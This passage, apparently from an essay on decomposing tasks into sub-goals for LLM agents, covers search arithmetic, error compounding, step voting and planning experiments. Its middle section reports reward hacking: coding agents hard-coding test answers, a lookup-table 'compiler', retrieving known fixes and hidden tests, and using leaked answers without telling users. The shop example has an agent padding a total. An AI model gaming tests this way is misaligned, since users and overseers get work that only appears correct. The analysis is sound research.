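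Suppose the shop's scaffold produces four versions of the October report, and the judge is a model call that reads the report and the covering message but not the script. The value column gives the hours of bookkeeping each version would save the owner over a year. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | What the agent did | Judge's score (0–10) | Value to the owner (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrected the refund line and explained it in two sentences | 8 | 12 |
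| B | Found the faulty line and asked before changing it | 6 | 10 |
| C | Reran the old script and reported that it had found nothing | 2 | 0 |
| D | Added $3,500 to the total, with a neat table and a full page of explanation | 9 | −5 |

The scaffold delivers D, the only candidate that leaves the owner worse off, even though the judge ranks A, B and C in the right order. If the scaffold had stopped after three candidates, she would have received the best one, so the extra search caused the harm. Picking at random from the four would have saved her 4.25 hours on average. A satisficing loop that accepted any report with the right total might have delivered A or D, depending on which the model wrote first, whereas the judge's selection delivers D in either order.

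The same mistake occurred in a real search on the C compiler task. Zhao and colleagues wrapped each coding agent in an outer program that calls it repeatedly and treats every complete version of the code as a candidate. With one search method, AIDE, the program builds on the version with the highest score on the visible tests. In one run, OpenAI's Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looks up the answers. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

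Designers can't close the gap just by leaving out selection, at least with Claude Code. Zhao and colleagues also ran a method without selection, in which each version revises the last and the final one is the result. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points whether or not the outer program selected. Selection can still amplify a poor measure. Codex had its largest gap with a method that always keeps the best version so far, and a third agent, OpenCode, had its largest with AIDE. The other possible causes are the visible tests, which the agents had as their target, and habits the models learned in training.

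### Sub-goals as training rewards

In all the scaffolds described so far, a sub-goal is a piece of text that an operator can remove by deleting it from the prompt. Training can instead build the pursuit of sub-goals into a model's weights.

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) used an LLM only once, at the start. They tested their method in TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which the player makes an item through a chain of intermediate ones. They showed the LLM fifty sample games and had it write two short programs. One splits a game into sub-goals, and the other returns 1 if the player has reached a given sub-goal and 0 if not. They then trained two small networks, a "manager" that proposes sub-goals and an "employee" that carries them out. The employee receives the current sub-goal but not the final goal. Its training reinforces the actions from attempts in which the second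 program returned 1, with more weight on short attempts. Only the manager's training rewards the finished item. The employee's weights are therefore optimised for a test that an LLM wrote, without reference to the user's goal.

The trained pair finished 56 per cent of games, against 52 per cent for Prasad and colleagues' split-on-failure agent running on the much older GPT-3.5, and took 3 seconds per game where that agent took 164. With GPT-4o the older design reached 58 per cent, so the trained pair's advantage is mainly speed. The more informative result came when Lu and colleagues broke the link between sub-goals and goal by replacing a quarter of the item names in the sub-goals with wrong ones and training again. Vague sub-goals did much less harm than these wrong ones, which cut success to 9 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a network trained without any sub-goals.

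Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *StructRL*, applied the idea to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The robots worked in simulated kitchens. An LLM splits a command such as packing a lunch into sub-goals, and the simulator detects when the robot completes each one. A sub-goal earns a reward only after its prerequisites, so closing the lunchbox before the food is inside earns nothing. The reward for sub-goal *i* is

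λ<sub>*i*</sub> = 0.6 / (1 + *T*<sub>*i*</sub>/*D*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time since the last rewarded sub-goal and *D*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average time this step took in the demonstrations. A robot that keeps pace with the demonstrations earns 0.3 per sub-goal. Finishing the whole task earns 2.0. Trained this way, a robot model completed 49.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent under the best competing method.

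However, some of the robots collected the sub-goal rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. This is less surprising given the formula, because finishing the task accounts for a smaller share of the total reward as the number of rewarded sub-goals rises. The success rates below come from Yin and colleagues' comparison, and the middle column is 0.3 times the number of sub-goals.

| Average number of rewarded sub-goals | Total they earn at demonstration pace (finishing earns 2.0) | Success rate |
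|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 45.9% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 50.4% |
| 14 | 4.2 | 44.1% |
| 52 | 15.6 | 37.6% |

With five sub-goals, the reward for finishing is still larger than the sub-goal rewards combined. With fourteen, it is less than half their total, and with fifty-two, the robots did worse than with no sub-goal rewards. When Yin and colleagues capped the total reward for fourteen sub-goals, success recovered to 47.7 per cent, so the size of the total explains part of the decline. Giving the rewards earlier in each movement, while keeping five sub-goals, lowered success by three points, so timing explains some of the rest.

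Castelfranchi's sources of goals include learning processes that turn a means into an end, and the idling robots trained by Yin and colleagues are a modest example. The researchers rewarded intermediate results because these were supposed to serve the task, but the robots achieved them and left the task unfinished. This isn't much of a step towards motivational autonomy, because the behaviour is explained by a reward formula that people wrote.

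### Coding agents that satisfy the tests instead of the request

Companies train coding models in a similar way, with software tests in place of the simulator. As Gui describes it, a training environment contains a software project, a description of a fault and a set of hidden tests, and a model earns its reward when the tests pass. Training reinforces whatever made them pass. A user who later asks for a repair wants working software, and on most tasks the two coincide. Where they don't, the trained disposition and the request part company. (This is different from goal drift, the gradual departure from a goal over a long run.)

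Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the tests where the agents could read and edit them. Codex wrote expected answers directly into its program on 0.7 per cent of the 145 clear problems, Claude Code on 2.1 per cent and Gemini CLI on none. For the other nine problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers, so a correct program could fail them. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

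Nine problems is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three of those tested. Still, the agents rarely gamed the tests when honest work could pass them and did so far more often when it couldn't, which suggests that the risk is higher when a task has no honest solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, gamed the tests 37.5 per cent of the time on coding problems with no honest solution. A prompt discouraging this reduced the figure to 20.0 per cent. This is a fairly direct measurement of the designer's prompt against the model's disposition, since the prompt removed nearly half of the behaviour and the rest persisted.

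Agents also look for answers that already exist. SWE-bench Pro tests agents on bugs from real software projects, and it is most useful when they can't find the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. Gui removed every trace of the fix beforehand, but nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

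Evidence that models retrieve existing fixes needs more careful interpretation than evidence that they hard-code answers. A programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug will normally use that fix, and most users would be glad of it. Retrieval stops the benchmark from measuring skill, but it can still fulfil the user's request. Searching the disk for hidden tests, as some of Gui's models did, is harder to excuse.

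Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. Gui kept the scaffold fixed, which supports the general point that the differences between models come from training, but did not train any of the models and so can't identify which part of training is responsible. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to game tests and trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic uses in production, where it learned to game them. Because they supplied the information, the result shows that such training can create the disposition, but is weak evidence of how often it does so unaided.

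EleutherAI, a research group, trained two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploited tests. When researchers asked them to look for kinds of exploits they had not trained on, both found about 35 per cent. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited tests in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent. Both models had the same prompts, so an operator could not have told from the prompts that training had left one much more inclined to exploit tests.

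Such habits also arise by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to the card, some training environments for computer use rewarded the model for guessing login details, and the model then cheated in related ways in environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

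Training rewards more than passing tests. Anthropic also trains its models towards the values in its published constitution, and it reports that this model cheats successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The tendency to cheat is weaker but still present. When a coding environment happened to contain the answer, the model used it without telling the user about as often as most earlier models did, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

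## Mathematical arguments for breaking a task into steps

Splitting a task carries a risk, since rewarding sub-goals left some of Yin and colleagues' robots idle with the task unfinished. Designers still split tasks, and two calculations support this. The first shows that sub-goals reduce the number of possibilities a program has to search. The second shows how quickly small errors end a long run, so it is worth catching them at each step. Both are correct given their assumptions, but those assumptions fit some LLM agents badly.

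### Fewer possibilities to search

Suppose a program is looking for a sequence of moves that solves a puzzle. With *b* choices at each step and a solution *d* steps away, a program that tries everything visits about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> states, where a state is one arrangement of the puzzle. The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed in 1987 how sub-goals change this number. If *k* evenly spaced sub-goals lie along the route, counting the goal itself as the last, the program can make *k* short searches instead of one long one. It then visits about

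*k* × *b*<sup>*d*/*k*</sup>

states. With three choices per step and a solution twelve steps away, the full search visits 3¹² = 531,441 states. With four sub-goals, three steps apart, it visits 4 × 3³ = 108.

The saving grows with the length of the route. If the sub-goals stay three steps apart, doubling the route to 24 steps only doubles the 108 states to 216, while the search without sub-goals grows to about 282 billion. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) proves a similar result for hierarchical planners, which solve a simplified version of a problem before filling in the details. Under certain assumptions, their search can grow linearly with solution length instead of exponentially.

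Uneven spacing makes the search much larger. If three of the four sub-goals are one step apart and the last search has to cover the other nine steps, the total rises from 108 states to 19,692. Detours add much less, and evenly spaced sub-goals that reach the solution by a roundabout route of twenty steps still need only 972 states. Bad guesses also add little work in this example. At 108 states per attempt, a program could try about 4,900 useless lists of sub-goals before it had done as much work as the full search.

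This is a strong argument for sub-goals in a program that searches blindly, but the agent in the shop example picked one action at a time, and its model's training had already made most pointless actions unlikely. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, studied a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The benefit of planning at a simplified level depended largely on how much of the puzzle the program would otherwise have explored. It was exponential for a breadth-first search, which explores everything, and smaller for a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it gets stuck.

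For a model with good judgement, the saving could be slight. If on average only 1.1 actions per step are worth trying, a twelve-step search visits about 24 states, and the four sub-goals reduce this to about 15. That may not justify the extra planning call. This could partly explain why LangChain's own tests showed no significant benefit from a to-do list, although those tests didn't isolate the cause. The search argument applies better to scaffolds that explore many alternatives, as the outer programs around Zhao and colleagues' coding agents did.

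### Sub-goals that undo each other

Korf's formula also assumes that a sub-goal, once reached, stays reached. The standard counterexample is the Sussman anomaly, which Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) traces to Gerald Sussman's doctoral dissertation of 1973. It needs only three blocks and a rule that the agent moves one block at a time:

```
start:            goal:
                    A
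  C                 B
  A   B             C
```

The goal splits naturally into two sub-goals, "A is on B" and "B is on C". If the agent starts with "A is on B", it moves C off A to the table and puts A on B. It then can't move B onto C without taking A off again, which undoes the first sub-goal. If it starts with "B is on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A. A is then at the bottom of the pile, so the agent has to take the pile apart to reach it.

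The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. An agent that completes "A is on B" first, then "B is on C", has to redo "A is on B" and needs five moves. In the opposite order it can need seven. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, describes the remedy as working on the sub-goals together. The agent clears A as the first step towards "A is on B", completes "B is on C", then finishes "A is on B". Planning programs from the mid-1970s onwards could do this.

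A better list would also have worked here. If the list is "C is on the table", then "B is on C", then "A is on B", the agent never has to undo anything. Some problems can't be fixed this easily. Korf (1985) described the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, whose goal is naturally a list of pieces in their correct places. Every known method for solving it disturbs pieces that are already correct. Korf had the program search for useful sequences of moves and store each one as a unit, so that a sequence can disturb correct pieces partway through and restore them by the end.

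The same thing can happen in the shop if the plan is to "make October's total match the tills" and then "correct the refund line". The agent completes the first step by adding $3,500 to the total. Correcting the refund line then makes the script produce the right figure, but the extra $3,500 is still added, so the report shows $55,200. Prasad and colleagues' software would still count both steps as done, because it has no step for withdrawing a claim of success that was true when the executor made it.

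*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives sufficient conditions for every plan at a simplified level to be filled in to make a working plan, so that the planner never has to go back and choose another. A program can check these conditions reasonably quickly, but it needs a formal description of the actions and their effects. An LLM planner usually lacks this description, so the scaffold finds conflicts only as they arise.

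### How small errors end a long run

An agent can also fail with a perfect plan by getting one step wrong. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives the longest run that meets the target:

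*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to argue that tests with short questions understate progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on such a test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer.

| Accuracy per step | Run length at 50% success | Run length at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
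| 99% | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 513 steps |

Few shop owners would accept a bookkeeper who gets half the reports wrong, so the right-hand column, which requires 95 per cent success, is the more realistic standard. At that level, a model that gets each step right 99 times in 100 can be trusted with only about five steps.

The formula alone doesn't show that decomposition helps, because correcting the refund line and rerunning the report takes the same number of actions whether or not anyone lists them as sub-goals. Splitting the task helps only if it makes each step more accurate or lets the scaffold catch mistakes.

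Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out steps when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

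All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, within fifteen turns the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy would need to get about 95.5 per cent of turns right to have an even chance of completing fifteen without a mistake. Qwen3-32B started well above that level, so its accuracy must have fallen as the run went on.

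Accuracy might have fallen because the growing text made each step harder whatever it contained, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with answers containing a controlled share of errors. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. As they added errors, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, since a text full of wrong totals is fairly likely to continue with another.

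Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when a long record contained no errors, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it, which directly supports a scaffold that gives each sub-goal a fresh context. The call that corrects the shop's script may do better if its prompt leaves out the record of three failed attempts.

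However, Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason in text before they answer, showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models' training rewards correct results, which may make the existing text influence them less, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Either way, this reason for splitting up a task is probably weaker for current agents, most of which run on models that reason first.

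The researchers also measured how many additions a thinking model could do in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three models are now old, but the gaps between them illustrate the formula. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.81 per cent per step and GPT-5's to 99.99 per cent, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point.

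Keeping a running total is an artificial task, with one correct plan and no opportunity to notice and repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, though they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests. In the shop, comparing the report with the tills would expose many errors. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and lets the model try again with the same chance of success. This would raise a model's effective accuracy from 99 per cent to about 99.9 per cent, and its run length at even odds from 69 steps to nearly 690. A less accurate model with a good checker can therefore complete longer runs than a more accurate model without one.

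### Voting on every step

Many steps have no outside check like the till total. MAKER, a system from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, makes up for this by asking the model the same question several times. It accepts an answer as soon as that answer has *k* more votes than any other. (Here *k* is the required lead, not the number of sub-goals.)

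To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is

*p*<sup>*w*+*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

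*p*<sup>*w*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, and the ratio is always the same because *w* cancels out. So the right answer is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them must eventually win, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

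1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For a task of *s* steps, the chance of getting every step right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. If each vote has a probability *p* of 99 per cent of being correct, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. Requiring a lead of three votes then leaves an error rate of about one in 970,000 per step, and a lead of four leaves about one in 96 million.

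| Steps | No voting | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.90% | 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 | Effectively zero | 35.7% | 98.96% |

Increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes a million-step task from probable failure to near-certain success. This adds about one call per step, as the average number of votes needed rises from 3.06 to 4.08. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

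Decomposition reduces the compute that voting needs. If each vote covers *m* steps instead of one, two votes agree only when whole sequences match, and the compute needed rises by a factor of roughly 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. At 99 per cent per-step accuracy, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single steps, and blocks of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much. This may help explain why majority voting lengthened runs only marginally in Sinha and colleagues' tests, where a single reply covered many additions.

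Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They reported that the leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. In MAKER, each model call received a description of the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

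The researchers first tried several models on a sample of steps to estimate error rates and costs. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three. For short replies, the error rate was roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of finishing with a lead of two and 99.9 per cent with a lead of three. The run completed all of its more than one million moves without an error.

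The mathematics assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. Some steps had much higher error rates than others for no obvious reason, and one took eighteen rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any reply that was too long or in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding badly formatted replies, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The voting formula therefore doesn't fully explain the perfect result.

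Meyerson and colleagues chose MAKER's sub-goals themselves. They defined a step as moving one disk and put a strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt. This was fair for a test of execution, and the strategy was the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. But the result is little evidence of whether a model can find a good decomposition of an unfamiliar task. Meyerson and colleagues call that an open question, and they report promising early tests in which agents split up long multiplications themselves and voted on the splits.

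MAKER is an example of what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, because people fixed the plan and left the model only the next move. It completed a million correct steps in a row with very little executive autonomy, so a long unattended run is poor evidence of autonomy unless we also know who chose the steps. Meyerson and colleagues present the narrow scope of each call as a safety advantage, because a call with only one small job is easier to restrict and audit.

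### Steps that most votes get wrong

The voting formula favours the right answer only if *p* is above one half. When a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong votes agree, a required lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23 per cent chance of winning. Raising the lead to ten reduces this to 2 per cent, so more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

One such step is enough to spoil a long task, and average accuracy can hide it. Suppose a model is 99.9 per cent accurate on 194 steps of a 195-step task and 40 per cent accurate on the other. Its average accuracy is about 99.6 per cent. With that average and a lead of three, the formula gives a success rate of 99.999 per cent, but the true rate is about 23 per cent.

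In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle played on a single row of squares. Red pieces start on the left and blue pieces on the right, with one empty square between them. The player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces of each colour, the solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so with thirteen it takes only 195. As in the MAKER study, the researchers supplied the strategy.

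In the Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with twelve or more pieces a side, a few had error rates above 50 per cent. These errors happened because the model chose the right move but then dropped a piece when writing out the new position, which was a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help. If so, part of the difficulty comes from the puzzle's notation.

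Pushkin and Abbé object that the complete isolation of calls in MAKER's design makes such an error permanent. Each call receives only the current position. If an earlier call has lost a red piece, the next call has no record of how many there should be, so it continues from the wrong position. They call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Their remedy, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), gives the model a little more context when a step looks difficult:

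```
repeat until the puzzle is finished:
    ask for the next step several times, separately
    if all the answers agree: accept the step
    otherwise, until one answer leads by 3 votes:
        from the current position and from the one before it:
            ask for the next 8 steps
            discard replies that contradict steps already accepted
            count each reply's version of the current step as a vote
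    accept the winner
```

Looking ahead can expose a mistake, because a position with a missing piece may lead to contradictions a few moves later. Starting from an earlier step also helps. With fifteen pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74 per cent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

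For o4-mini, Pushkin and Abbé measured the following success rates over fifty runs:

| Pieces per side | Moves needed | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

GPT-5.2's results show even more clearly that length was not the main problem. With voting on isolated steps, it solved the 288-move puzzle 96 per cent of the time but never solved the 255-move one, which contained a step the model usually got wrong. LEAD solved both every time. But with Qwen3-235B-Thinking and fourteen pieces a side, plain voting succeeded every time and LEAD succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

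Pushkin and Abbé tested LEAD with parts removed and found that combining votes from different starting points mattered most. With thirteen pieces a side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76 per cent to zero without the combined votes, and to 28 per cent without the lookahead. On some of the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could complete any number of steps before a restart than when it had to stop after each one, so the smallest possible step was not always the best size.

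LEAD's extra reliability requires more tokens. For o4-mini with thirteen pieces a side, it used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps. LEAD also relies on disagreement between separate answers to detect a hard step. At seventeen pieces a side, GPT-5.2's answers often all contained the same mistake, so the software accepted it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-round answers from 17 to 70, which increased token use to 43.5 million per attempt.

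"Recovery" also overstates what LEAD does. It makes a wrong step less likely to be accepted, but it never reopens an accepted step. After accepting a mistake, it discards replies that contradict it, including correct ones. An agent working with real files can do better because it can keep observing the effects of its actions. If the shop agent corrupts the script at one step, rerunning the report several steps later can still expose the damage, provided that the call that reads the result also has the owner's request and can change the plan.

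## Controlled experiments on whether planning improves results

The search and error formulas show when splitting a task should help. Testing whether it does requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without a plan. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this or something close to it. Their results disagree, partly because "with a plan" can mean that a person wrote the plan, that the model wrote its own, that software made the model follow it, or that several agents divided it up.

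### A real plan against shuffled words

Adding a plan makes the prompt longer, and any extra text might change a model's behaviour. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used a dummy plan to separate the effect of the plan's content from the effect of extra text. Their agents handled simulated customer requests for an online shop, such as returns, exchanges and changes to an order. In some runs the prompt contained a plan that a person had written for that task. In others it contained the dummy plan, which had the same labels and number of words but consisted of words from the shop's policy in random order.

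The main comparison covers 265 pairs of runs, matched by model, task and repetition, across four models and 23 tasks. The success rate was 7.17 percentage points higher with the real plan than with the shuffled words. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 13.36 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a fairly large one. The models did about as well with the shuffled words as with no extra text, so it is unlikely that the real plans came out ahead only because the shuffled words confused the models.

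With a plan, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, Doubao Pro gained 4 and Kimi lost 1. Qwen and Kimi had nearly the same success rate without a plan (10 and 12 per cent), so that rate did not reliably predict how much a plan would help. No single model's gain was statistically significant after correction for testing several models. Success rates rose by 13.0 points on tasks that needed more actions and by 2.1 points on the rest. This comparison relies on one exploratory split of 23 tasks, but it is consistent with the idea that sub-goals matter more on longer tasks.

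The biggest uncertainty is what the plans' author knew when writing them, because Zhang and colleagues have no record of it. If the author had seen the solutions, the plans may have included part of the answer, and the experiment would be measuring the value of hints. When the models wrote their own plans, Qwen did slightly better than with the handwritten ones and the other three models did worse, though all these differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a good plan contains useful information, but much weaker evidence that a model can write a good plan.

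A pilot, *VReAct* (2026), suggests the opposite. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. The numbers are tiny, and the runs also differed in other ways. In one failure, the answer to each sub-question passed the system's checks, but the agent combined them into a wrong result.

### Declaring a plan and following it

A plan in the prompt may have no influence on what the agent does next. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three conditions. In the first, the model worked step by step without a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and then worked in the same way, with the plan in its prompt but nothing forcing it to follow the plan. In the third, software controlled the run according to the plan's structure.

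In the third condition, the model first chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list, a list that it revises after each step, a tree of sub-goals for separate worker calls, or a search in which several complete plans are carried out and a judge picks the best attempt. The tests were household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing bugs from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified).

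A rule-based program compared each unenforced plan with the agent's actions. It counted a run as following the plan's order only if every step it could check appeared in that order, with or without other actions in between. All figures below are percentages averaged over repeated runs.

| Test | Model | Kept planned order | Success: no plan | Success: plan in prompt only | Success: enforced, model's choice of kind | Success: enforced, best kind |
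|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
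| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 43.2 | 37.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for runs that kept their order. That range leaves out WebArena, where the rate reached 68 per cent, and Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench.

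Runs kept to the planned order less often when the plan was longer. On ALFWorld, 37 to 50 per cent of runs with four or five planned steps did so, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Some decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If every step had the same independent chance of occurring in order, DeepSeek's 37 per cent on the shorter plans would imply about 23 per cent on the longer ones, close to the observed 21. Qwen and Gemma fell well below the rates this calculation predicts.

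These rates are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan also isn't always a fault. A shop run that dropped the mistaken step "re-import the missing sales" and fixed the refund line would fail the test for keeping to its plan, even though the owner should be fully satisfied with the result.

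Still, an unenforced plan made almost no difference to the success rate. Across the twelve rows, the change ranged from −2.4 to +4.4 points and averaged 0.7.

### What enforcement adds

Enforcing the plan raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench. These results use whichever of the four kinds of plan turned out to work best, which nobody running an agent on a new task would know in advance. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, the success rates were 72 and 41.5 per cent. Across all twelve rows, enforcing the model's own choice was still about 11 points better than leaving the plan in the prompt, or 6 points better without ALFWorld.

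This gain may not come from keeping to the plan, because the software in the third condition also made extra model calls, revised plans and sometimes started again. The fixed list comes closest to testing enforcement alone. Compared with an unenforced plan, it left DeepSeek's average success over the four tests unchanged, but raised Qwen's by 3 points and Gemma's by 14. Without a plan, Gemma was the weakest of the three models on every test except Mind2Web. Holding a model to a list seems to help mainly when the model would otherwise lose track of the task.

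The search plans, which produced the 92 per cent, also had the advantage of giving the agent three or four attempts at most tasks, each from a fresh copy of the environment. To test the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues gave DeepSeek three attempts without a plan and had the same judge pick one. On ALFWorld this reached only 53 per cent, so extra attempts don't explain most of the gain there. On SWE-bench it reached 41.0 per cent, slightly more than search did and about 3 points less than the best kind of plan. Fresh copies are also easier to get in a simulated kitchen than in a shop, where an agent that has already re-imported a month of sales can't try its second plan on untouched data.

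Tree-shaped plans did best on SWE-bench, even though the agent completed few of their steps. DeepSeek's trees averaged nearly fourteen steps, of which it completed about two, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5 per cent of runs. Enforcement controlled the order of the steps but didn't ensure that the agent did them all, and presumably many bugs didn't need the remaining ones.

The models also did no better at choosing which kind of plan each task needed than if the same mix of choices had been assigned at random. Another model graded the ALFWorld plans before execution for how sensible they looked, but its grades barely predicted success, with a correlation of at most 0.18. Reading an agent's plan may therefore be an unreliable way to decide whether to approve it.

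### Tasks that no plan-free agent had solved

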